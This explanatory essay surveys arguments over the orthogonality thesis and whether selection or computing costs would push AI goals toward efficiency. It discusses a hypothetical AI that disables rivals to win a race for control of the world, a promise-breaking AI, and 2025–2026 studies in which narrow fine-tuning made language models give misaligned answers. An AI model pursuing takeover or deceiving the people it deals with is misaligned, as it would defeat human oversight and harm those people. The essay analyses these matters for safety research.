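- **Goals about the outside world.** Some useful algorithms may work by optimising sensory data, such as a reward signal. Redirecting them to paperclips, or to human welfare, might take a constant fraction of the AI's resources. Christiano thought this might be the same problem as the first, described differently.
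- **Goals in everyday behaviour.** An AI's goals may have to shape its medium-sized decisions as well as its overall plans. If it devotes only a billionth of its storage to its goals, there is a limit to how finely they can guide what it does, so complicated goals may take slightly more work.

An AI could store a complicated goal indirectly, as "whatever is written in that envelope". Christiano anticipated this and argued that even the pointer might take more space than the simplest possible goal. He offered all three as examples of how the thesis could fail, but gave more weight to how little anyone understood such systems.

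Yudkowsky asked whether an AI at 95% efficiency would be at much of a disadvantage. Christiano called the loss "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic", and gave a toy model in which two projects race and the more productive one takes over the world. In the model, luck typically raises or lowers productivity by a factor of two. He estimated that a project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time.

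To check this, assume that the logarithm of each project's productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ln 2, or 0.693, and that the projects' luck is independent. The difference between the two logarithms then has a standard deviation of

√2 × 0.693 = 0.980.

The handicap moves the average difference by ln(1/0.95) = 0.051, which is only 0.052 standard deviations. The weaker project therefore wins with probability

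Φ(−0.052) = 0.479,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Christiano's figure is correct.

This result depends heavily on there being one race with two entrants and a great deal of luck. If luck typically changed productivity by only 10%, the handicapped project would win 35% of the time. If luck stayed at its original level but the winner were the project with the higher total log productivity over 100 independent rounds, the handicapped project would win 30% of the time, and over 1,000 rounds, 5%. As Christiano noted, a 5% loss matters more when luck averages out and when there are more competitors.

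### How a small cost compounds

A long competition is different because the winners of each round start the next one with more. Suppose one lineage of AIs doubles in size each period, while the other pays a 5% overhead and so multiplies by 1.9. After t periods, the second lineage's size as a fraction of the first's is

0.95^t.

The table compares this with an overhead that starts at 5% and halves each period, and with one that the lineage has only in the first period.

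| Periods | Constant 5% | Halves each period | Paid once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 14 | 49% | 90% | 95% |
| 90 | 1% | 90% | 95% |

The selection argument works only if the overhead is roughly constant, as in the first column. A constant overhead, however small, eventually makes a lineage negligible compared with its rival, whereas a lineage with a shrinking or one-off overhead stays nearly as large as its rival forever.

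In the table, the 5% reduces the lineage's whole size each period. If it reduced only the growth, so that one lineage grew by 10% per period and the other by 9.5%, the second would be half the size of the first after about 152 periods.

Christiano's first two sources of overhead might well be constant, because an AI would have to keep controlling its internal processes or redirecting its algorithms for as long as it ran. The third might shrink as the AI grew, since a description of a paperclip takes up a smaller share of a larger memory. Most of the work of expressing the goal in terms of quantum fields might need doing only once. Nobody has measured any of these for a superintelligent AI. A paperclip maximiser would also have a strong reason to reduce its overhead, and might be good at it.

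Even in the first column, the weaker lineage keeps growing as it falls behind, and after 14 periods it is nearly 8,000 times its original size. To eliminate it, the stronger lineage would have to take its resources or leave it with no room to grow.

### Ants and plankton

A commenter on Lumpenspace's post gave ants as a counterexample. Ants are extremely successful because they suit their environments, even though evolution improves them slowly. The commenter suggested that small, simple AIs might outcompete very clever ones if they could reproduce using very few resources, mutate quickly and copy useful tricks from competitors. Lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with humans to control the future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

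That is probably right about a war between humans and ants, but it changes the question from which creatures survive to which ones rule. Ants and humans have both survived, so if the question is survival, the argument gives no reason to expect that only systems that value intelligence will be left.

Intelligence also uses energy, so an AI might do better with a smaller mind, like the sea squirt that digests part of its brain. Suppose a more powerful planner uses ten more units of energy a day than a simpler one and finds 50 that the simpler one would miss. The AI should run the more powerful planner. But once every source of energy has an owner and there is nothing left to find, that planner loses ten units a day, and selection favours the simpler one. More intelligence then makes the AI less efficient, although the selection argument treats the two as if they rose together.

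A member of Carlsmith's audience asked whether locusts would have to be intelligent. Carlsmith replied that they would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, especially if they had clever opponents, but accepted that a simple replicator might win in some conditions. He also doubted that competitiveness has a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

Competition in nature tends to produce variety. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* points out that plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the others. An organism has limited energy, so being better at one thing usually means being worse at another. When a species becomes very common, others can also benefit from specialising against it or living off it, which biologists call frequency-dependent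 selection.

The same could happen to AIs that value efficiency. Suppose they all compete for the same cheap electricity, so their number is multiplied by 1.2 − 0.4x each period, where x is their share of all AIs. Other AIs use different sources and stay constant in number. The AIs that value efficiency increase while they are rare, but stop increasing when x reaches 0.5, so half of all AIs still have other goals.

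Millidge also argues that competition gave animals affection, play and anger because these help them to cooperate, explore and punish cheats. If so, selection can lead agents to value many useful things for their own sake, and intelligence and efficiency are only two possibilities. Millidge adds that AIs with enough computing power might not need such values, since they could calculate when to cooperate instead of relying on a general liking for it.

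### An early winner

Premise 1 fails if one AI gets far enough ahead to prevent any competition. Lumpenspace treats this as the crux of the dispute. A paperclip maximiser doesn't need the best goal for a long contest if it can end the contest early. A commenter on Berglas's post observed that an AI with a head start would try to do this, because removing rivals would help it make more paperclips.

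The head start would not have to be enormous. With a constant 5% handicap like the one in the table, an AI that began at twice the size of its nearest rival would stay ahead for 13 periods, and one that began at a hundred times the size would stay ahead for 89. Either lead might last long enough for the AI to disable its rival.

Lumpenspace replies that an AI that had defeated its rivals would still need intelligence to repair itself, manage its territory, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully predict. But these are reasons to want intelligence as a means to other goals. Without rivals, nothing would eliminate an AI for using 5% more resources on thinking than it had to, so a sole ruler could value paperclips for their own sake.

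Rivals could still arise inside a single AI. Berglas expects any very large AI to consist of many components running on many computers, and thinks a component that began improving itself would come to dominate the rest. Christiano has a similar worry about processes that spread themselves. Animals face a similar danger from cancer, in which some cells multiply at the expense of the body, though most human bodies suppress it for decades. An AI could have better defences than a body, because it could copy its programs exactly and compare the copies. If the copies never varied in their goals, selection could not favour some goals over others. But these precautions might also prevent useful changes and leave the AI badly prepared for new problems.

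Control could also come from agents other than a paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith considers deliberate limits on competition, such as bans on creating locusts or restrictions on colonising space. He finds such limits frightening because they would require intense foresight and control, and could lead to tyranny or stagnation. But he also thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this control. If the limits worked, which AIs survived would depend more on the goals of whoever imposed them than on selection.

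## Goals that an intelligent system could not hold or keep

An intelligent system could not hold some goals, could not act on others and would not keep others for long, even if it had no rivals. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Armstrong all defend the orthogonality thesis and accept exceptions of this kind. If these exceptions together ruled out every AI that lacked a desire for efficiency, efficiency would be a universal final goal.

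### Contradictory goals

An AI could have the impossible goal, mentioned earlier, of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Suppose its utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the AI is certain that it can't succeed, every action has an expected utility of 0, so it has no reason to choose one action over another. If it thinks there is a tiny chance that arithmetic is inconsistent, it has a reason to investigate that possibility.

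A system can have a contradictory goal even though it can't achieve it. Armstrong's example is the goal of disproving modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "the street is wet" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet". He expects an intelligent system to realise quickly that disproving it amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

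### Goals that are too big or too hard

Bostrom accepts that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have complex motives, because it would have nowhere to store them. A thermostat that stores a single number, for example, can't have the goal of promoting human welfare. Such a system might also lack the processing power to connect complex motives to its decisions.

Large machines have the same problem with larger goals. Armstrong excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or twenty years to consult. Such a goal is easy to define. A panel of 100 switches has 2^100 settings, or about 1.3 × 10^30. An AI could easily have the goal of keeping as many switches on as possible. But if its goal counted each setting as good or bad with no pattern, it would need a list with one bit for every setting, which would take up about a million billion times as much storage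 as the known digits of pi.

Most of the possible goals about this panel have no description much shorter than the list. Limited memory therefore rules out nearly all goals if we count them as mathematical functions. But hardly any of the goals people argue about are ruled out, because anyone who can describe a goal has already stored the description in their brain.

A goal can also be short to state but intractable, like Yudkowsky's goal of making the hash of the universe's state equal 0. Arbital names the hash SHA512, whose 512 output bits look random, so any given state has about a 1 in 10^154 chance of producing 0. To improve on chance, an AI would have to know the whole state of the universe and predict how its own actions would change it.

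Smaller versions of this goal are difficult but possible. Finding an input whose hash begins with 20 zero bits takes about a million guesses on average, and 40 zero bits take about a trillion. A machine that made twice as many guesses per joule could expect to get one more zero bit for the same energy. Efficiency therefore affects how well a machine can pursue such a goal. But it affects a person paid to find hashes in the same way, so this is not an objection even to the strong form of the thesis.

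### Goals about how to think

Some goals specify how an AI must reason as well as what it must achieve. The Arbital article gives the example of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. Yudkowsky does not claim that the thesis covers such goals. An AI that wanted to calculate pi without ever considering how long a method would take, for instance, would plan poorly because good planning would violate its goal.

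The goal of saving one's own computation for its own sake partly belongs among those an intelligent system could not hold or keep, because it can lead a machine to plan less than one whose only goal is to compute digits of pi. The orthogonality thesis does not imply that a machine with this goal could be as capable as any other, so it is an odd goal to claim every intelligent AI must have.

### The desire to be stupid

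Bostrom gives the example of a mind that urgently wants to be stupid. It can have this goal, but it won't stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how a system with such a goal could have become intelligent. He also mentions an AI that would have the goal indirectly, because it wants to impress people who would like it to be much less efficient.

Whether a desire to be stupid would stop an AI from staying intelligent depends on how urgent the desire is and what the AI can do to satisfy it. An AI that couldn't alter its own program might stay brilliant for years while it looked for someone to damage it. One that wanted to be stupid only from the year 2100 would have a reason to stay intelligent until then, so that it could make sure the change happened.

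An AI can also give up its intelligence without any such desire. The LessWrong Wiki describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself so that the stronger one could control everything.

Armstrong also excludes the goal of being much less efficient. An AI without that goal need not want to be efficient, just as most people have no desire to be either slow or fast runners.

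Goals that refer to the AI itself can also cause other problems. Armstrong mentions an AI that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. That statement is a truth that the being's own rules could not prove, so becoming more intelligent would not help the AI. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examines self-referential contradictions as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard account of AI goals.

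### Circular preferences

Omohundro imagines someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If he starts in Palo Alto with $150 and each drive costs $5, he can make 30 drives, each to a city he prefers to the one he is leaving, and end up back in Palo Alto with no money.

Omohundro also describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution would remove this flaw only if shiny bumpers were common enough to matter. Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would look for its flaws before anything exposed them, and remove them until it behaved like an agent that maximises expected utility.

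This argument tacitly assumes that the agent values what it loses, because Omohundro judges losses by the agent's own values. The driver would have no complaint about losing the $150 if he had no other use for money or if he enjoyed the drive. Similarly, an AI with unlimited free electricity would lose nothing it cared about by going round in circles if it had nothing better to do with the time.

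So the argument applies to agents that already want resources for some purpose. It gives them a reason to avoid waste, but only as a means to that purpose. It can't show that an agent must want resources, or want to save them, for their own sake.

### Are there coherence theorems?

People often support Omohundro's conclusion by citing "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility risks throwing away something it values. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

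- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

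Losses and exploitation are not part of the theorem. Showing that violating each condition leads to a loss takes a separate argument, and Thornley thinks that argument fails for the completeness condition.

His objection depends on the difference between indifference and a "preferential gap". A person with a preferential gap might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if someone added a dollar to the egg. If the person were indifferent, the added dollar would make them prefer the egg.

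An AI could have a gap like this between time and energy. Suppose plan A takes 100 seconds and 8,000 joules, and plan B takes 200 seconds and 2,000 joules. The AI has no exchange rate between seconds and joules, so it prefers neither. Plan A− takes 100 seconds and 8,100 joules, so it is plainly worse than A. The AI might swap A for B, and then B for A−. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a plan that uses 100 more joules than A and saves no time.

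Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. Having given up A, the AI will refuse A− and keep B. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. So an AI could avoid this kind of waste without deciding how many joules one second is worth. It would have to remember what it had turned down, but that seems a modest requirement.

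In the comments, one reader answered with a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every move between cities. Suppose the agent would pay to go from Palo Alto to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley. Unless it demands payment to return from Berkeley to Palo Alto, it can lose money by travelling in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The theorem also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, since the agent can price every move, and it measures the loss in money, so the result matters only if the agent wants money.

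By the end of the exchange, they mostly disagreed about which results to call coherence theorems. The reader agreed that such theorems can't show that AI is dangerous without a further argument that AIs will pursue goals. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the more moderate position that coherence arguments describe a pressure towards goal-directedness.

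### What coherence costs

Even if incoherent preferences can lead to losses, an AI might lose more by removing them. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects the claim that advanced AI will avoid every exploitable preference. He is less sceptical than Thornley about completeness, and suspects it can be defended if the aim is only to predict an AI's behaviour. But he finds no exploitation argument for continuity. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to some outcome might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of it, and also a penny to avoid a 0.01% chance. These choices may be odd, but they do not guarantee a loss.

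Bales also points out that company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Z, X, Y and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards presumably keep voting because nobody manages to exploit the cycle, or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk of exploitation.

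An AI has to use computation to make its preferences coherent. Suppose the pi calculator has a circular preference that wastes 1,000 operations a day, and finding and removing it would take a billion. The repair would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to save as many operations as it used. If the hardware won't last that long, leaving the preference alone is more efficient. Bostrom makes a similar point that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker may lose little by having inconsistent beliefs, and may save mental effort.

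An agent with circular preferences might also object to having them made consistent. Someone could fix the driver's preferences by building a successor that prefers Berkeley to Palo Alto but shares his other two preferences. The successor would pay to get from Palo Alto to Berkeley. The original driver prefers Palo Alto to Berkeley, so he would see the successor as paying to make things worse.

Finally, Bales argues that we can infer nothing about what an AI will do merely from knowing that it maximises expected utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It may want a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, in which case its preferences only look circular. If we have enough freedom to choose the utility function, we can describe any behaviour as maximising something.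 We cannot call the three pennies wasted without a premise about what the agent wants, and Omohundro's argument relies on the same hidden premise.

Bales concludes that exploitation may push AIs towards coherence, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. This is weaker than Omohundro's conclusion, but more plausible for machines with limited computing power.

### When an AI would change its own goals

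An agent that judges changes by its present goals will usually refuse to alter them, as Gandhi refused the pill. Bostrom lists four exceptions:

- Signalling. If others can see an agent's goals, it may adopt the goal of keeping its agreements, so that they will trust it.
- Other agents' preferences. Others may care what the agent wants, and it may change to please or frustrate them.
- Preferences about its own goals. An agent may want to become compassionate, for example.
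- Storage costs. Part of a goal may take more memory or processing than it is worth.

In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes an agent with an extreme preference about its own goals. Its utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero, so its best plan is to overwrite that function. People have less peculiar preferences about their own goals. Bostrom suggests that someone may decide to have a child partly because they want to become a person who loves their child for its own sake.

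Storage costs matter most here, because they are a case in which the cost of computation changes the final goal itself. Suppose that keeping part of a goal costs an agent c units of utility, that the part has a probability p of ever affecting a decision, and that the agent would lose L units if it had to make that decision without it. The agent should delete the part if

c > p × L.

Suppose the pi calculator could produce 1,000 more digits with the memory taken up by the bakery instructions mentioned earlier. Suppose also that it has a one-in-a-million chance of being put in charge of a bakery, and that running one without the instructions would be as bad, by its present standards, as losing 10 million digits. The expected loss from deleting the instructions is then only 10 digits, so it should delete them. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected loss would be 10,000 digits and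 it should keep them.

Consulting the instructions can take more resources than storing them. If the AI made a billion decisions and used 1,000 operations to consult the instructions each time, it would use a trillion operations. It could avoid most of this by first checking whether it was running a bakery, but the instructions would still take up memory.

The AI makes this calculation with its whole utility function, including the part about bakeries, and accepts a small expected loss in bread for a larger gain in digits. Once it has deleted the bakery instructions, it has no reason to restore them. If someone gave it a bakery the next day, it would value the ovens only as a source of heat, power or parts.

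Omohundro thinks an AI is unlikely to change its goals to save storage space. That seems right for an AI in a data centre, where even a very long description of a goal would take up a tiny share of the memory. An AI on a small machine would have more reason to save space.

### A promise to Alice

James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström develop the signalling exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. In one counterexample, an AI promises to reward a woman called Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose the AI wants only paperclips, Alice's help would let it make 100 more, and rewarding her would mean making 20 fewer.

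Once Alice has helped, the AI does better by breaking its promise and keeping the reward, which leaves it with 100 paperclips instead of 80. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so the AI gets nothing. If the AI first rewrites its utility function, where Alice can see it, so that breaking the promise counts as a loss of 50 paperclips, then breaking it is worth 100 − 50 = 50 and keeping it is worth 80. Alice can now trust the AI, so she helps, and it ends up with 80 more paperclips than it would have had, which is an improvement even by its original goal.

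The trick works only if the AI needs something from others and they can observe its goals, and a good reputation might make it unnecessary. But a more intelligent AI is more likely to notice opportunities to use it, so its final goals will partly depend on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues therefore see a conflict with orthogonality.

Such examples count against the claim that goals and intelligence can combine freely in every environment, but not against the claim that each combination is possible in some environment. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need to impress anyone, so it can keep its goal. The published paper added the word "Strong" to its title, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, which makes clear that its target is the claim about every environment.

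The claim about some environments is closer to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend. They claim that certain agents are possible, not that those agents would keep their goals in every environment. Even in the example, the AI combines high intelligence with a pure desire for paperclips until it makes the change.

### Whether any limit requires a desire for efficiency

These limits would force efficiency into every AI's final goals only if they ruled out every goal that omits it. They don't rule out the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible. That goal is consistent, short enough to fit in a very small memory and easy to make progress on. It concerns a result rather than a way of thinking, and the AI would calculate fewer digits if it became stupid. The AI's preferences needn't be circular either, because more digits are always better.

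An AI with this goal could still come to value efficiency for its own sake later. To trim its goal, it might replace a complicated part with a simpler approximation, such as a fixed preference for speed, though it could usually keep the same rule as a means to its original goal.

Signalling could more directly give an AI a reason to value economy for its own sake. Suppose the owner of a data centre rents computers only to AIs that verifiably dislike using electricity, whatever they could do with it. The pi calculator produces a million digits a day on its single computer. If it adopted the dislike, it could rent 100 computers, and although it would produce 5% fewer digits on each, it would produce 95 million a day in total. It would therefore have a good reason to adopt the dislike. But if the owner also sold electricity and preferred tenants that wasted it, the same AI might have an equally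 good reason to start valuing waste for its own sake.

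## Whether goals can be separated from beliefs and abilities

An AI that calculates pi on limited electricity can save effort by storing how many digits a kilowatt-hour is worth, such as 2.5 million, and using that number to choose between methods. The number is partly a belief, about how many digits a kilowatt-hour can produce, and partly a value, because it matters only to an AI that wants digits. If a capable machine consists largely of numbers like this, its goal may not be a separate part that engineers could replace. Perpendicular axes would then be a poor way to represent intelligence and goals, even if every combination of the two were possible in principle.

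### The obliqueness thesis

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor developed this idea in 2024. Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, reconstructed from Nick Land's writing, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. According to Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making every agent's values the same. Taylor compares this to steering a boat in a current, where the pilot has some choice of destination but cannot ignore the current.

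Taylor's main argument starts from the fact that nobody has enough computing power to calculate expected utilities exactly in a complicated world. Real agents therefore use approximations, and simpler agents tend to have inconsistent preferences. Taylor expects preferences to become more consistent as intelligence increases, partly because inconsistent ones can lead to losses. The ideal agent with a separate utility function would then be only a limit that real agents approach, and their values would change as they approached it.

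Thornley and Bales dispute how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Even if it is strong, it affects the form of an agent's preferences more than their content. A less capable AI that calculates digits of pi might have circular preferences that a more capable one would lack, but the same is true of AIs that make paperclips. Consistency doesn't favour wanting digits, paperclips or saved resources over wanting the others.

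As a model of a limited reasoner, Taylor uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It runs a betting market among programs, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the market's probability for one of these can settle at many different numbers. These probabilities resemble "values" in that logic doesn't determine them. But it is hard to know in advance which statements they concern, and the algorithm keeps revising them to fit its other conclusions, so they neither stay fixed nor converge on an answer that all reasoners would share.

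Taylor suggests that a system whose utilities were symbols in the same logic would revise them in the same way. That seems plausible for a goal like "human welfare", which nobody has fully defined, but less so for a goal like calculating the digits of pi. With more reasoning, an AI may revise its belief about whether the trillionth digit is a 7, but its goal of finding that digit will stay the same.

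Human minds fit Taylor's description better than the pi calculator does. People's values change as they talk and reflect, and no one has found a part of the brain that stores final goals and is unaffected by these changes. Taylor adds that someone can switch from calling altruism their final goal to calling selfishness that goal and still behave much as before, because most of what people do would serve either.

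### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor also argues that one can trade beliefs for values without changing an agent's choices. Suppose an AI can run a plain program or an optimised one that takes hours to set up. A power cut would interrupt either program, but it would set the optimised one back more. The first AI in the table thinks there is a one in five chance of a power cut. The second gives power cuts twice as much weight but cares half as much about what happens in one.

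| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a power cut | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Plain program: utility with a power cut / without | 600 / 1,000 | 300 / 1,000 |
| Optimised program: utility with a power cut / without | 100 / 1,100 | 50 / 1,100 |
| Expected utility of the plain program | 920 | 767 |
| Expected utility of the optimised program | 900 | 750 |

Doubling the weight of a power cut changes the weights from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing each by their sum, 1.2, gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The doubled weight and the halved utility cancel out, so every expected utility is divided by 1.2. Both AIs therefore run the plain program, and they would agree about any other pair of programs too. Someone who saw only their choices could not tell whether an AI thought a power cut was more likely or cared less about what happened during one.

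Taylor infers that if the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false for beliefs, it is probably false for values too. Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay for paperclips likewise replaces a strange desire with a strange belief. Taylor points out that more intelligent people would revise their beliefs about which aliens are likely to pay and change their plans accordingly.

However, evidence can lead the two AIs to choose differently. If the second AI learns from experience that power cuts happen one day in five, and keeps its halved utilities, the plain program has an expected utility of 860 and the optimised one 890. The second AI then switches to the optimised program, while the first stays with the plain one. The exchange lasts only if the AI never corrects its odd belief, or if no evidence bears on the question. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake has no belief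 about aliens to correct. An engineer who could read the two AIs' code might also find the probabilities and utilities stored separately, even if the AIs made identical choices. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from limited computation.

### When the concepts change

A more intelligent agent is likely to adopt better theories of the world, and these may lack the concepts used to state its goal. Suppose an AI wants to finish a calculation as soon as possible, and then discovers relativity. A clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, so "as soon as possible" is incomplete unless it specifies which clock to use. The difference would rarely matter on Earth, but an AI with computers orbiting several stars would have to choose a clock, and its original goal might not determine which one.

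If the new theory only added detail to the old one, the agent could translate its goal exactly. Taylor thinks real changes are more like discovering that a house has extra rooms, and that the familiar rooms connect differently from how the map shows them. The agent then has to distort something to make the old map fit. Researchers have proposed ways to carry a goal from one theory to another, but Taylor finds none satisfactory and doubts that a satisfactory one exists. A commenter replied that a general method might still exist, and that the failure to find one so far is very weak evidence against it.

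Another reply is that successful theories reproduce most of what the old ones got right. General relativity gives almost the same answers as Newton's theory for slow objects in weak gravity, and a paperclip is still a bent piece of steel to someone who knows quantum mechanics. The goal of making paperclips may be unclear in borderline cases, but it is still the same goal.

It is also unclear whether better concepts would make an agent's goals simpler or more complicated. Some writers expect goals to become simpler, as theories often do. Others point out that people have more complicated goals than dogs, and that mathematicians want to prove theorems most people couldn't state.

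The weak form of the orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which are likely, so it is compatible with even a strong tendency for values to change with intelligence. Taylor is more interested in the strong form, because anyone forecasting advanced AI needs to know which combinations of intelligence and values arise naturally. But the obliqueness thesis does not specify how strong the tendency is. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees away from full convergence, but admits that it is unclear what question this answers. The obliqueness thesis also does not predict that values will drift towards efficiency in particular.

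### Why learned values save planning

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge makes an argument about orthogonality "at runtime" based on how much computation it requires. Orthogonality at runtime means that a single system could switch between arbitrary goals while operating, whereas orthogonality "in design" means that engineers could build a system for any goal.

A system needs separate parts to switch goals freely. A world model predicts the results of each action, a reward function scores them, and a planner searches for the plan with the best score. If engineers replace the reward function, the system will pursue a different goal. But planning every decision from scratch takes an enormous amount of computation. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning instead learn a policy, which maps situations directly to actions, or a value function, which estimates how good a situation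 is. These systems do most of their computation during training and reuse the results.

Suppose a planner considers ten actions at each of five steps, so it evaluates 100,000 sequences per decision. Training a policy takes as much computation as evaluating a billion sequences, but using it takes almost none. The policy saves computation if the system makes more than 10,000 decisions with the same goal. If the goal changes every 1,000 decisions, the planner needs only a tenth as much computation as retraining the policy each time.

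These savings make the system less able to pursue other goals. A policy that works very well for making paperclips may be useless for making staples. A system can save even more by learning only the facts that affect its reward, but it will lack information that another goal would require. Millidge expects practical systems to fall between complete flexibility and complete specialisation.

Readers objected that the thesis had always been about design, and Millidge agreed that his idea needed a better name, perhaps "well factoredness". The argument doesn't refute the strong form either, because the extra computation is needed for flexibility, not for any particular goal. A machine that only ever makes paperclips can use the same kinds of shortcut as one that only ever makes medicines.

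An AI could come to act as though it valued efficiency for its own sake because of the conditions it was trained in. Suppose engineers train a pi calculator while electricity is scarce, and electricity then becomes free. A version that plans from scratch will notice the change and use as much as it can. A version with a learned policy may keep economising, because it learned to act as if electricity were scarce. If the engineers had trained it with plentiful electricity, it might have learned to be wasteful instead.

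### Values as filters

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 paper by Francis Heylighen, argues that an intelligence without built-in values would not work at all because of the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which of an action's countless possible consequences are worth considering. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go roughly 4 × 10^88 ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2,000 forms. No computer could evaluate them all, so an intelligent system needs a way to determine in advance what is relevant.

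In animals, perception involves values. A bitter taste both predicts that food is poisonous and gives a reason to spit it out, and eyes pick out dangers and opportunities while largely ignoring the background. Heylighen concludes that knowledge and values evolved together, and that a realistic intelligence cannot keep them apart.

A limited mind almost certainly needs a filter on what it considers, but that filter can serve many different goals. Chess programs ignore nearly all possible games by concentrating on positions that look promising. Programmers have also written strong programs for losing chess, in which players try to get rid of all their pieces. These programs ignore most possible games too, but they concentrate on positions that an ordinary chess program would avoid. A paperclip maximiser could likewise concentrate on the kinds of action that had led to paperclips before.

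The values of evolved creatures also do not automatically carry over to machines. An organism dies if it stops taking in energy, so organisms evolved drives to find food. A language model's power supply is maintained by equipment and staff at the data centre, and according to Heylighen, this flow of energy plays no part in the AI's decisions. If so, the AI would have no built-in reason to value energy unless its makers supplied one, for example through a penalty term in training. Heylighen warns that AIs selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently could evolve such values.

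Heylighen still thinks that the orthogonality thesis fails for language models. They avoid the frame problem by predicting plausible continuations of human writing, and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. If asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, such a model would not propose using human bodies, because almost nothing in its training makes that suggestion plausible. This is a reasonable account of where a model's good behaviour might come from, but if it is right, different training should produce different values.

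### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues took a safety-trained language model and trained it further on insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model could then give misaligned answers to general prompts unrelated to code, including ones as simple as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

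Zhang and colleagues trained models on several other narrow subjects, such as risky financial advice. They tested the models on 1,414 ordinary user questions, 320 questions about harmful topics and 24 from the original research, and used other AI models to score the answers. In most cases, the more closely a model fitted its narrow training data, the more harmful its answers to other questions became. The researchers also tried different schedules for how quickly a model learned from the financial data, hoping that one would teach the bad advice equally well without making other answers as harmful, but they found no meaningful improvement.

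The damage was uneven, with harmlessness scores ranging from 73 on some questions to 99 on others. Before the narrow training, the models' internal activity in response to a question predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores. The effect of training on a model's conduct therefore depended partly on how the model already represented the questions.

These results support Taylor and Millidge's view as a description of current networks. A financial adviser who is dishonest about money but honest about everything else is easy to imagine and needs no unusual intelligence. Yet Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that training produces general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. So with present methods, some combinations of abilities and values are harder to produce than others, even when the goal itself is no harder to achieve.

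However, the models may not have acquired a new goal. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. This suggests that further training can partly erase earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain.

None of these experiments tested whether a model trained to use fewer tokens would also try to save money or electricity. If the effects of narrow training can spread widely in other cases, developers should not assume that a length penalty affects only output length.

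### Measuring what models prefer

Even if a network does not store its goals separately, it may choose as if it had a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. For each model, they then estimated the utility of every outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. According to their formula, the model should prefer x to y with probability

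Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the two means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, for example, the model should choose the first outcome about 92% of the time.

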